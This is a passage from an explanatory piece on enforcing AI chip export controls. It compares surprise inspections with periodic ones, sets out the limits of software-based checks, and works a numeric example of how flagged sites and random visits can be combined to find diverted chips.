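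An operator with enough warning of an inspection could bring chips back for the visit or move undeclared ones out. The March text of the Act calls for "periodic" audits, but Rehman objects that this does not guarantee surprise and argues for random visits or very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. Visits also need the host country's permission, which China may be unwilling to give for controls it opposes.

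The two sides disagree partly because they have different adversaries in mind. Software may catch a reseller who moves chips for profit and knows little about their internals, but it offers much less protection against a government with a well-equipped laboratory. They also disagree about what a passing result should mean. Using software to decide where to send inspectors is safer than treating a pass as proof that the operator has followed the rules.

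Suppose an agency can inspect 20 of 1,000 sites a year, and ten sites have diverted chips. If it chooses at random, it will visit an average of 0.2 of those ten sites a year, or one every five years. If a software check flags eight of the ten, along with 12 honest sites, inspecting all 20 flagged sites would find eight diversions in one year. But the agency would never visit the two sites whose operators had defeated the check, so it should reserve some inspections for sites that pass.
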